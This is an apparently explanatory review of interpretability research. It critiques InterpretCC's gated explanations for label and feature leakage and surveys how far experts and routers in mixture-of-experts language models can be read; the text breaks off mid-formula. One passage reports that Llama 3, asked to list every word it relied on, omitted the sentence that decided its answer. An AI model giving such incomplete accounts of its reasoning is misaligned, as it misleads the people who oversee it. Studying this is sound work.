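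For two other datasets, of news articles and film reviews, the groups are the ten main classes of the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books. Software assigns each word to the class closest in meaning, so "school" goes to social sciences. In the news data, the model used the "Language" group most often, 18,335 times. Swamy and colleagues suspect that this group collects words that have little to do with any Dewey class. If so, a reader can learn almost nothing from its name about the words in it.

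The feature groups for the breast-cancer data may be mislabeled. Swamy and colleagues describe the 30 features as ten measurements for each of three cell nuclei, and group them by nucleus. But the standard version of this dataset contains the mean, standard error and largest values of ten properties, such as radius and texture, across all the nuclei in an image. The three groups therefore probably correspond to these three statistics, not to three cells. If so, an explanation that named "cell 3" would mislead a doctor even if the model had used exactly that group.

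The eighth dataset is synthetic. Its groups come from the clusters used to generate the data.

### Accuracy and the number of features used

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. For the courses, it shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on students who passed and the accuracy on those who failed. The plain network mixes all the features.

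| Data | Plain network | Neural additive model | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-processing course | 82.81 | 85.20 | 90.75 | 84.90 |
| Geomatics course | 72.96 | 65.12 | 71.92 | 81.58 |
| Water-treatment course | 73.93 | 73.11 | 82.89 | 78.34 |
| African-cities course | 74.90 | 71.39 | 77.80 | 72.08 |
| Breast cancer | 89.70 | 88.77 | 78.19 | 94.85 |
| News topics | 89.93 | – | 85.72 | 90.35 |
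| Film reviews | 91.12 | – | 88.21 | 91.75 |
| Synthetic data | 86.67 | 87.85 | 89.51 | 89.47 |

Group routing matched or beat the plain network on most datasets, so limiting each network to one group did not reduce accuracy much. Some of the gains are small in absolute terms. The breast-cancer test set held a tenth of the 569 patients, so the lead of 5 percentage points over the plain network amounts to about three patients. Feature gating misclassified about seven more patients than the plain network did. Swamy and colleagues suggest that accurate predictions on these data require more features than the gate selected.

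The group-routing figures for the courses, which average 79.2 per cent, are also somewhat inflated because each is the best of the three groupings for that course. When the same grouping method is used for all four courses, the average is 78.0 per cent for GPT-4's groups, 77.1 for the learning dimensions and 75.1 for the paper-based groups. The plain network averages 76.2. GPT-4's groups did at least as well as the expert ones, although the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

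Feature gating used about 10 per cent of the 45 course features, or four or five per student. It used 40 per cent of the breast-cancer features, about 12 per patient. It kept 60 per cent of the words in film-review extracts, which were only seven words long on average.

### What 56 teachers preferred

Swamy and colleagues showed 56 teachers the predictions for four students on the signal-processing course, along with explanations from four models. Two were the InterpretCC designs, and the others were a neural additive model and a self-explaining neural network (SENN), which learns its own concepts during training and weights them for each case. The teachers rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria and ranked the criteria by importance. The overall score is the average of the ratings, weighted by those rankings.

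| Criterion | Weight | Feature gating | Group routing | SENN | Neural additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.23 | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.28 |
| Actionability | 0.21 | 3.77 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| Completeness | 0.16 | 3.67 | 3.10 | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Conciseness | 0.12 | 3.68 | 3.72 | 2.82 | 3.13 |
| Overall | | 3.78 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.20 |

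Feature gating did best overall. Group routing scored almost the same as SENN, but SENN beat it on trustworthiness and on completeness (having enough detail to understand why the model made its prediction). Group routing had the lowest completeness score of the four.

The displays differed in ways that probably affected the ratings. For InterpretCC, teachers saw graphs comparing the student's behaviour with that of average passing and failing students. For the neural additive model, they saw a bar chart of importance scores for 15 of its 180 inputs (45 measures over four weeks), without the curves normally used to explain such a model. Teachers may have preferred the comparison with other students, which could have been shown for any of the four models.

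The scores are also ratings, which don't test whether the teachers understood the models. Nobody asked the teachers to predict what a model would do if a student watched more videos. They also did not learn whether the models' predictions were correct, so the trustworthiness scores cannot show whether their trust was justified. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists were confident that they understood their plots but noticed fewer than half of the problems in the task.

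### When the choice of group decides the answer

Swamy and colleagues describe InterpretCC's explanations as guaranteed to be faithful to the model, and in a comparison on the synthetic data they list its faithfulness as "always 100". This figure follows from the design rather than from a measurement, because if the gate drops a group, that group's network does not run and cannot contribute to the sum.

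But the guarantee does not cover the gate, which is a black box that receives every feature, including those in groups it drops. As an extreme example, suppose a course model has groups for video habits (A), forum habits (B) and quiz results (C). Group A's network always outputs 1, meaning a pass, and group B's always outputs 0. The gate selects A if the student's average quiz mark is at least 50 and B otherwise, so it never selects C.

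| Quiz mark | Videos watched | Selected group | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | A, video habits | Pass |
| 70 | 0 | A, video habits | Pass |
| 30 | 20 | B, forum habits | Fail |
| 30 | 0 | B, forum habits | Fail |

For the first student, the explanation lists only video habits. But the prediction would be the same if the student had watched no videos, and it would change if the quiz mark fell to 30. Every prediction depends only on quiz marks, which never appear in an explanation. Video habits are not a sufficient explanation, because the prediction can change while they stay the same.

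The weights can have the same effect. Suppose the gate always selects group A, but gives it a weight of 0.9 for students with good quiz marks and 0.1 for the rest. Group A's constant output of 1 then becomes a score of 0.9 or 0.1. Unless the software rescales the weights to add up to one, the gate again determines the outcome, and the explanation presents the gate's weight as the importance of video habits.

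An inspector who tried different inputs on group A's network would quickly see that its output never changes. The problem is harder to notice in feature gating, where a single network handles every selection. That network could learn to predict a pass whenever the first feature is selected and a fail whenever the second is, regardless of their values.

### How a code can arise in training

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a code can arise without anyone designing it when a selector network, which chooses features, is trained together with a predictor network, which uses them. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises every selected feature. Because the selector receives the whole input, it can compute the answer and encode it in its choice of features, which keeps the predictions accurate while using very few features.

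They demonstrated this on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The selector might, for example, reveal one corner pixel for every 0 and a different corner pixel for every 1. Both pixels are almost always black, so their values are useless, but the position of the revealed pixel identifies the digit. A selector and predictor trained together reached 96.0 per cent accuracy from one pixel per image. A separate predictor trained on random selections reached 11.4 per cent on the same pixels, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

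They proved that such a code exists whenever there are at least as many features as possible answers. A pass-or-fail prediction from 45 features meets this condition because it has only two possible answers.

A second problem is that an explanation can omit a feature that determines which others matter. Troponin is a blood protein that indicates heart damage. For a patient with chest pain and abnormal troponin, a heart scan helps to predict the risk of death. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use troponin to choose between the two images and reveal only the chosen one. Unlike the corner pixel, the image affects the prediction, but the explanation omits the blood test that made it relevant.

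This second problem seems more likely in group routing, since the gate is designed to choose which group matters for each case. InterpretCC also meets the two conditions that encourage codes, because its gate and prediction networks learn together and training favours small selections. These conditions make leakage possible but don't show that it happens.

### A definition of leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let S be the set of selected features, x_S their values and y the outcome. A selector has no label leakage if

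p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

for every possible case. The left side is the probability of the outcome given the selected values alone. The right side adds the knowledge that this selector chose those features. If the two differ, the choice itself carries information about the outcome. Feature leakage has the same definition, with the values of the hidden features in place of y.

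*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example with three features, a, b and c, which are independent, fair 0-or-1 coin flips. The outcome matches a 90 per cent of the time when c is 1, and matches b 90 per cent of the time when c is 0. The selector reveals only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. For someone who knows only the value of a, the chance that the outcome matches it is ½ × 90 + ½ × 50 = 70 per cent. For someone who also knows that the selector chose a, the chance is 90 per cent. The extra 20 percentage points come from c, which the explanation does not include.

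Leakage also makes the share of features used an unreliable measure of simplicity. Oosterhuis and colleagues give an example with two features, each 0 or 1, where the task is to predict their sum:

| First feature | Second feature | What the selector reveals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The first feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | The second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | The second feature is 0 | 1 |
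| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The selector reveals only three of the eight values in the table, but each case looks different, so a predictor that uses the code can recover both features every time. Likewise, InterpretCC's use of 10 per cent of the course features does not prove that those features contain most of the useful information.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage of either kind if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values that the selection reveals. For a gate that always selects exactly one group, the probability of choosing group A could then depend only on A's values, the probability of choosing B only on B's, and so on, but all the probabilities must add up to one. If only A's values change, only A's probability could change, and the total would no longer be one. So if the groups can take any combination of values, each probability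 must be the same for every student, and a gate that picks one group to suit each student always leaks.

Their method, SUWR, satisfies the condition by revealing features in stages. It must make the first choice without seeing any feature values. Each later choice depends only on values already revealed, and the method never withdraws a feature. In tests where the sign of one feature determined which others mattered, SUWR revealed that feature in every case.

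### Earlier remedies

Jethani and colleagues proposed a remedy called REAL-X, which trains the predictor first, on random selections of features, and only then trains the selector. Because those selections are random, the predictor cannot learn a code from them. But the selector can still omit a feature that guided its choice, as in the troponin example.

Puli and colleagues later found this problem in REAL-X. They gave it a simulated task in which one feature determined which other feature mattered, and let it reveal only one feature. On at least 80 per cent of inputs, it revealed the feature that mattered and hid the one that determined which mattered. It did the same on every image in a task with pictures of cats and dogs.

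Oosterhuis and colleagues used ten binary features and calculated the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of revealed features. REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and TabNet all exceeded this limit, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet predicted the outcome perfectly from two features, although the outcome depends on all ten.

The same problem can occur in explanations that a language model writes. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge invented film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the two adjectives, so that the first one described the film. In more than 70 per cent of cases, Llama 3 listed the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was right.

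### Hide&Seek: replacing hidden features with random values

Most selectors replace hidden features with a fixed value such as zero, which makes it easy for the predictor to tell which features are missing. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, use random values instead. For each feature j, the predictor receives

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

where xⱼ is the actual value, x̂ⱼ is a random draw from the values that the feature takes in the data, and the mask mⱼ lies between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 passes on the actual value and a mask of 0 replaces it completely. The replacement looks like an ordinary value, so the predictor cannot easily identify the hidden features. The selector and predictor can still learn together, which is much faster than some alternatives. On one benchmark, Hide&Seek took 5 seconds, REAL-X 76 seconds and INVASE 79 minutes.

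Ellinson and colleagues tested how often each method identified a "switch feature", whose sign determines which other features matter. A method that replaces hidden features with zero can hide the switch whenever it is positive. The predictor learns that a zero means "positive", so it loses no information, but the explanation omits the switch half the time. INVASE identified the switch in about 51 per cent of cases and L2X in about 58 per cent. The median for Hide&Seek was 100 per cent.

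REAL-X also identified the switch every time in this test, and Ellinson and colleagues classify it as free of leakage. This does not contradict the failures that Puli and colleagues found, because they let REAL-X select only one feature, while here it could select as many as it needed.

Hide&Seek was less precise on more realistic data. Ellinson and colleagues took the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, many of whose features were strongly correlated. They then generated artificial outcomes with age as the switch. On three such tasks, Hide&Seek found 87 to 96 per cent of the relevant features, but 28 to 39 per cent of the features it selected were irrelevant. When predicting actual defaults, it had an AUC of 0.770, almost the same as INVASE's 0.771.

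The claimed guarantee against leakage applies only to an idealised version in which every mask is exactly 0 or 1 and the replacements fit the values of the selected features. The practical version uses fractional masks and draws each replacement separately. A feature with a mask of 0.4 counts as unimportant even though 40 per cent of its value passes through.

Even for the idealised version, the argument has a gap. It assumes that leakage is impossible if the altered data have the same distribution as the original data, but the selector can still decide when to hide a feature. Let w be a coin flip that determines the outcome and u an independent coin flip that has nothing to do with it. The selector always hides w and treats u as follows:

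| Outcome (w) | u | What the selector does | Value the predictor receives for u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Reveals u | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Hides u | 0 or 1 at random |
| 0 | 0 | Reveals u | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Hides u | 0 or 1 at random |

The predictor receives two values that look like independent fair coin flips, just as in the original data. But it is right 75 per cent of the time if it predicts whatever value it receives for u. An explanation would name u or nothing, never w. Training may not find this code, since revealing w part of the time would be more useful. The experiments showed no sign of such a code, so they are better evidence for Hide&Seek than the proof is.

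Feature gating could use random replacement directly. Group routing would need a larger change, because it drops the unselected networks instead of giving them blank inputs. It could, for example, run every group's network with a fixed weight and give the unselected ones random values from other cases. In the example with constant outputs, both networks would then run for every student and the total would never change, so the gate could no longer determine the outcome. However, the random values would add noise to every prediction.

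### The authors' reply

Swamy and colleagues deliberately made the gate a black box. They argue that users want to know which features or concepts the model used and how important each one was, because users can act on this information. Explaining why the gate selected them would complicate the model and its explanations, and Swamy and colleagues think users could not act on that explanation. They add that anyone who needs it could replace the gate with a readable model, such as a set of decision trees, which could show that the gate selected a group because certain features exceeded certain values.

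A teacher with limited time may prefer the shorter explanation. But this reply works only if we can describe what the model used without counting the gate, and the quiz example shows that we may not be able to. Swamy and colleagues include the statement "the model did not use any other aspects to make this prediction" in a sample explanation. That is true of the group networks, but the gate used all 45 features. If a teacher acted on the quiz model's explanation and persuaded a failing student to post more in the forum, the prediction would stay the same. It would be more accurate to say that the model selected these features after processing all 45.

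A gate built from trees would help the inspector only if the trees were small enough to read. If each tree could use all 45 features, the gate itself would mix many features, and the inspector would face the same problem again.

### Has anyone measured leakage in InterpretCC?

Swamy and colleagues report no test for leakage in InterpretCC, and the later papers tested other methods. InterpretCC's explanations may therefore be sound, or its gate may carry much of the information.

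In one experiment on InterpretCC, each group's network was more accurate on the cases that the gate sent to it than on the cases meant for other groups, by about 23 per cent on the signal-processing course and 12 per cent on the breast-cancer data. The networks may have specialised in their own features, but the constant networks in the quiz example would show the same pattern. Group A's network always predicts a pass, so it would do well on the students the gate sends to it and badly on the rest.

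A direct test would hold the gate's selections and weights fixed and swap the selected groups' values between students. If accuracy barely fell, those values could not matter much. Another test would train a small model to predict the outcome from the list of selected groups alone. If it did nearly as well as the full model, the choice of groups would contain most of the information.

Neither test would detect the troponin problem, in which the selected values matter but the explanation omits the feature that made them relevant. An inspector could look for it by keeping the selected group's values fixed, replacing all other values with those from another case, and letting the gate choose again. If the prediction changed, the named group was not enough to explain the original result.

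## Mixture-of-experts language models: are the experts easier to read?

InterpretCC's gate selects input features. The routers in mixture-of-experts language models perform example routing instead, choosing which sub-models process each token of text.

### What a mixture-of-experts layer computes

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, for each token. Each layer updates this vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has N such networks, the experts, and computes

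y = g₁(h)E₁(h) + g₂(h)E₂(h) + … + g_N(h)E_N(h)

where h is the hidden vector, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(h) is its weight. To set the weights, the router multiplies h by a table of learned numbers, which gives each expert a score. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into positive weights. All other experts get a weight of zero and do not run. The layer then adds y to the hidden vector.

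OLMoE-1B-7B is an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Each of its 16 layers has 64 experts and uses eight for each token, so only about 1 billion parameters are active at a time. Its routing sparsity is 8/64, or 0.125, where a lower figure means sparser routing.

The formula is a sum of terms, like an additive model, but every term takes the whole of h, and attention has already mixed information from the earlier words into h. As with other example routing, someone who knows which experts ran still can't tell from that which words mattered.

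The choice of experts still carries a lot of information. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight experts out of 64, and the model makes a new choice for every token in every layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that security researchers worry a record of these choices could reveal what a user typed. The choices can carry this much information whether or not a person can make sense of them.

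### Superposition

Dense networks are hard to read partly because of superposition, which means representing more concepts than the network has dimensions. (Papers on superposition call these concepts "features", but they are patterns inside the network and not input variables.)

A vector of two numbers has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can store three concepts at angles of 120 degrees, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, the network multiplies the vector by that concept's direction, number by number, and adds the results. If only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero corrects them to 1, 0 and 0. If the second and third concepts are both present, the vector is (−1, 0) and each of their readings is 0.5, half the true strength. Storing concepts this way, called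 superposition, therefore works well when they rarely occur together.

Superposition also makes individual units harder to read. The first number in this vector changes with all three concepts, so it is polysemantic. A unit can be polysemantic even without superposition. Two concepts stored as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) do not interfere with each other, but each number still responds to both.

Splitting a network into experts might reduce superposition, because concepts in different experts cannot interfere. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this on toy models that had to compress and reconstruct 100 numbers, most of them zero, each standing for one concept. The dense model had 20 dimensions, and the mixtures divided the same 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model stored the most concepts per dimension, and that ratio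 fell towards one as the number of experts rose.

The dense model also reconstructed the numbers more accurately in every test, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Superposition was useful to it.

Each of the three mixtures had 20 to 25 per cent of its experts active, so this trend reflects the number of experts and not routing sparsity. Separate tests with two or three experts, one active at a time, suggested that sparser routing also reduces superposition. The method of counting concepts may have exaggerated the trend, because it divides by the number of active experts, which was 1, 2 and 5 in the three mixtures. This division is correct if the formula weights each expert by how often it runs. But Chaudhari and colleagues also describe these weights as average gate weights, which add up to one. In that case, the division alone would lower the figure for the mixtures with more active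 experts.

In these toy models, the concepts an expert represented were related to the inputs it handled. Experts that represented exactly one concept without interference handled an average of about 10 per cent of all inputs, but 67 per cent of those in which that concept was the only one present. However, 461 of the 1,000 experts in this test represented no concept without interference.

### Probing the neurons of real models

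Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for a similar difference in 12 language models, six dense and six with experts. They used k-sparse probing, which tests how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. Here a neuron is one of the internal units of an expert or of a dense feed-forward network. For each of 58 concepts, such as "verb" or "denominator of a fraction", the method works like this:

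1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which are examples of the concept.
2. For each neuron, compare its average activation on the examples with its average on the other tokens.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences, and train a simple classifier on those neurons alone.
4. Test the classifier on tokens left out of the training.

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). A high F1 at k = 1 means one neuron is enough to detect the concept. If the score is low at k = 1 but rises as k grows to 64, the network represents the concept across many neurons.

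Single neurons in the experts often had nearly perfect scores. Dense models did worse in all four concept categories (parts of speech, mathematical notation, computer code and ordinary text), and the gap was largest at k = 1. Total size alone cannot explain the difference, because OLMoE-1B-7B also did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model with a similar total number of parameters, though the two models also differ in depth and training data.

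Models with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128. But Mixtral's experts have 14,336 neurons each and Qwen3's have 768, so expert size could also be responsible. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think Mixtral's developers probably made its experts from copies of a dense network, which would also help to explain why those experts specialise so little.

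The probe also tests only whether a single neuron is enough to detect denominators, not whether that neuron responds to anything else. A neuron that also responded to recipes would get the same score if the test contained no recipes.

### Did the test favour the experts?

Herbst and colleagues tried every layer of each dense model and every expert of each mixture, then reported the best result for each concept. The mixtures therefore had many more chances of a good result. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it, which made the test sets smaller. The table shows the number of layers or experts tried and the average size of a test set, both calculated from the models' dimensions.

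| Model | Routing sparsity | Candidates | Neurons in each | Average test tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 11,008 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 14,336 | 313 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 768 | 78 |

The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate true accuracy by chance. For example, if 100 experts each had a probe that was right 90 per cent of the time, and each probe was tested on 78 tokens, the highest score would typically be about 97 per cent. Sparser models have more candidates and smaller test sets, so this effect alone could produce some of the trend with routing sparsity.

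Testing only the routed tokens can also inflate the scores. The 5,000 tokens were evenly balanced before this filter, but Herbst and colleagues do not describe balancing them again afterwards. If 95 per cent of the tokens sent to an expert are verbs, a classifier that always answers "verb" has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.97, even if the neuron it uses is worthless. A search for the best expert would tend to pick such cases, in which the high score comes from the router separating the verbs rather than from a neuron doing so.

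The filter could also bias the comparison against the experts. If the router sends only mathematical notation to an expert, its probe must distinguish denominators from other symbols, which is harder than distinguishing them from ordinary prose. The overall direction of the bias is therefore uncertain.

Herbst and colleagues defend both choices, saying they wanted to compare the best each design could do and to measure what an expert represents among the tokens it processes. A stricter test would choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, keep the classes balanced after the filter, and give both kinds of model the same number of candidates. The results make it plausible that experts have cleaner neurons, but they leave the size of the advantage unclear.

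### Describing what an expert does

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean, a person might be able to describe the whole expert in one sentence. To test this, Herbst and colleagues examined every expert in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they searched 62,500 short texts for the places where it changed the hidden vector most, measured by the length of gᵢ(h)Eᵢ(h). They gave a language model 20 of the 40 strongest examples and the words that the expert's output made more likely, and had it write a one-sentence label. The language model then used the label to sort 20 examples, half from this expert and half from others in the same layer. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8.

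The labels describe small jobs more often than broad subjects. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, and its label was enough to sort all 20 examples correctly. Another completes the terminology of role-playing games. Some labels were too narrow. One expert was labeled as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming" because a few examples contained words such as "defeat" and "dominate", but it also responded to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", and the label had an F1 of 0.18.

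All the examples, including those used for testing, came from the strongest 40 of the 62,500 pieces of text. A label can therefore score well without describing what the expert does the rest of the time.

Herbst and colleagues also checked whether the labels predicted an expert's effect on new sentences. They chose 30 experts from OLMoE and had a language model write 20 test cases for each from its label alone. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run at "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert ranked first, or at least in the top eight, among the 64 experts in its layer by contribution to the target word.

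But being in the top eight is weak evidence, because only eight experts run for each token and the others contribute nothing. Almost any expert that runs and helps at all will be in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was idle 80 per cent of the time, but an average expert in OLMoE is idle for 87.5 per cent of tokens anyway. The test does show that the labels help to predict when an expert runs, since experts ran much more often on sentences written for them. To show that an expert caused a prediction, the researchers would have had to remove that expert and run the model again.

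Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad domains. Part of their evidence is a score for how much the words an expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and in late layers the scores were highest with the most clusters. However, merging clusters can lower this kind of score but never raise it. Finer clusters would therefore tend to give higher scores even for an expert on a broad topic, so the pattern does not settle whether experts are narrow or broad.

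### Explaining the router's choice

Describing an expert's output does not explain why the router chose that expert. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied that choice with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates the hidden vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. For OLMoE, the list has 32,768 entries, of which 32 are nonzero for any token. Each entry, called a latent, ideally stands for one concept.

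Lasy and colleagues wanted to know whether the concepts that lead the router to an expert belong together:

1. For each expert, they calculated its margin, the difference between its score and the score it had to beat.
2. They estimated how much removing each latent would reduce the margin, and selected the 20 latents that most specifically supported choosing that expert.
3. A language model described every latent from the text that activated it most.
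4. Software sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters, and the researchers counted how many clusters each expert's 20 latents fell into.

The count would be one if an expert covered a single domain, and about 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) = 16.6 if its latents were unrelated. The average was 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. An expert's latents are therefore more alike than a random selection, but its inputs still cover many subjects. For example, one expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

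The counts depend on the method. A broad domain such as medicine could occupy several of the 50 clusters, so requiring a specialist to occupy only one is very strict. The procedure also assigned each latent to only one expert. If closely related latents were assigned to other experts, an expert's list would have had to include less related ones, which could have raised its count. But the figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it, which would put the experts even closer to chance.

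Lasy and colleagues found that the router's choices depend on many concepts at once. They trained classifiers to predict those choices from the latents. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the average F1 was 0.79 with all 128 active latents, but only 0.28 with one latent per token.

Unrelated concepts may end up in the same expert for two reasons. First, text about spices rarely contains C code, so the two can share an expert without interfering, just as rarely combined concepts can share the dimensions of a vector. Second, training usually penalises uneven use of the experts, so if a batch of text is mostly about medicine, the router must spread medical tokens over all the experts to avoid the penalty.

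RouterInterp uses the latents to write better explanations. For each of an expert's 45 most important latents, a language model compares text where the router chose the expert with text where the latent was active but the router did not choose the expert. The model then writes a description that covers all the cases. Another language model uses the description to judge 100 new passages, 15 of which contain tokens sent to the expert. The table gives the average F1.

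| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

These scores are not comparable with the F1 of 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, because their test had equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 on a balanced test, but 0.26 when 15 per cent of the examples are positive. A label that leads to the right answer for 80 per cent of positive examples and 80 per cent of negative ones scores 0.80 on the balanced test and 0.55 on the test with 15 per cent positives. Lasy and colleagues also used ordinary passages instead of only those where the expert had its strongest effect. On the ordinary passages, 19 per cent of the labels made for OLMoE with the older method were so narrow that they scored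 zero.

The new explanations are far from complete. On gpt-oss-20b, more than half of the "yes" answers they led to were wrong. Covering 45 latents instead of 25 added about 90 tokens to each description but raised the score by only 0.03. Understanding all the routing in gpt-oss-20b would require 768 such descriptions, one for each expert.

### Do experts specialise by subject?

Researchers disagree about how far experts specialise. Several developers have reported that text from different fields activates different experts, while Mixtral's developers found no obvious pattern by topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute the conflicting results to how the router works. The router multiplies each token's hidden vector h by a matrix P to score the experts, so the scores of two tokens differ by P(h₁ − h₂). Tokens with similar hidden vectors must therefore get similar scores. Tokens with different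 vectors can also get similar scores, because a router that reduces a long vector to 64 scores has to ignore many differences. In five models, similar vectors did get similar scores, and different vectors sometimes did too. Two texts activating the same experts is therefore weak evidence that the model represents them in the same way.

Three of their experiments show how misleading expert use can be:

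- They took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 language models, and recorded which experts processed them in three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different authors shared about 60 per cent of their most-used experts. Solutions to different problems by the same author shared about as many. Who wrote a solution mattered about as much as which problem it solved.
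- They gave a model pairs of related prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain or in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts while reading both prompts. While it wrote its answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompt stage showed which would happen.
- In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts. The difference appeared only once the model began to answer the question.

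The Wimbledon result may depend more on how the model begins its answer than on what the prompt is about. Late layers prepare the model's next words, and gpt-oss-20b begins its answers in a fixed format. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this format makes the hidden vectors similar across prompts on different topics. They found no comparable effect in a model without such a format.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, claim that a small "standing committee" of experts receives most of the routing weight in every subject. They gave three models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and sorted its 57 subjects into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they averaged the weight the router gave each expert and listed the top experts, as many as the model uses for one token. They measured the overlap between two domains' lists as the number of experts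 on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was about 0.87. For a model that uses eight experts per token, two domains with that overlap would share about seven and a half of the eight on average.

The committee consists of experts that rank consistently high in more than 80 per cent of the domains. It had between one and five members in each layer and received up to 70.5 per cent of the total weight. Blocking it in any one of the layers highlighted in the paper reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share of correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not compare this with blocking other experts, so removing any heavily used expert might do similar damage.

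A more serious difficulty is that, by default, they recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whether the subject is law or chemistry, and the model must then produce a letter. Given the Wimbledon result, similar expert use at that point is expected, and it provides little evidence about how the model processed the legal or chemical terms earlier in the question.

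The concentration figures fit this explanation. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when one expert receives all of it. If OLMoE used the same eight of its 64 experts equally for every question, the coefficient would be 1 − 8/64 = 0.875, and the measured average was 0.896. For Qwen3, the corresponding figures are 0.938 and 0.947. Qwen3's higher value follows almost entirely from using eight experts out of 128 instead of 64, so it need not mean that larger pools of experts concentrate the work more.

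Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. They again found small committees with a large share of the weight, but the members often differed from those on MMLU. Of the 14 layers for which they give both results, only one had the same committee, and six had no member in common. The committees may be stable across the subjects of one exam, but the same committees do not handle every kind of text.

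### How clean neurons can coexist with mixed routing

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. For example, half of an expert's neurons could respond to C code and the other half to spices. A probe would find neurons specific to each concept, but the router's choice of that expert would not indicate a single topic, because it would send the expert both kinds of text. A label based on the expert's strongest effects might mention only the code. That label would be accurate for those cases but useless for predicting what else the expert does.

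Keeping neurons clean may even lead a router to mix unrelated concepts in the same expert. Lasy and colleagues argue that concepts compete for space only with others in the same expert, so a router can keep an expert's neurons clean by giving it concepts that rarely occur together. Such concepts will often be unrelated.

By contrast, the bracket-closing expert's output is easy to describe, but the expert runs on many kinds of token. On a scale from 0 (no different from the layer's average) to 1, the words it promotes score 0.349 and the tokens it receives score 0.065. An expert in an earlier layer that handles fragments of mostly Asian and African names scores lower for its output (0.130) than for the tokens it receives (0.176).

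An inspector therefore has to decide what to look for. A description of an expert's output helps predict what removing that expert would do. Explaining why the model treated two sentences differently requires understanding the router's choice, which is the part people can explain least well so far.

### Geometric routing

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) presents a model designed to make the router's choice of experts easier to read. The router maps each token's hidden vector to a position in a 64-dimensional space, where each expert also has a learned position, called its centroid. It then chooses the experts whose centroids are closest in direction to the token's position. Experts with similar centroids run on similar tokens, so an inspector can map the experts from their centroids without running text through the model.

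The experts are also extremely simple. Each one computes

output = u × s(d · h)

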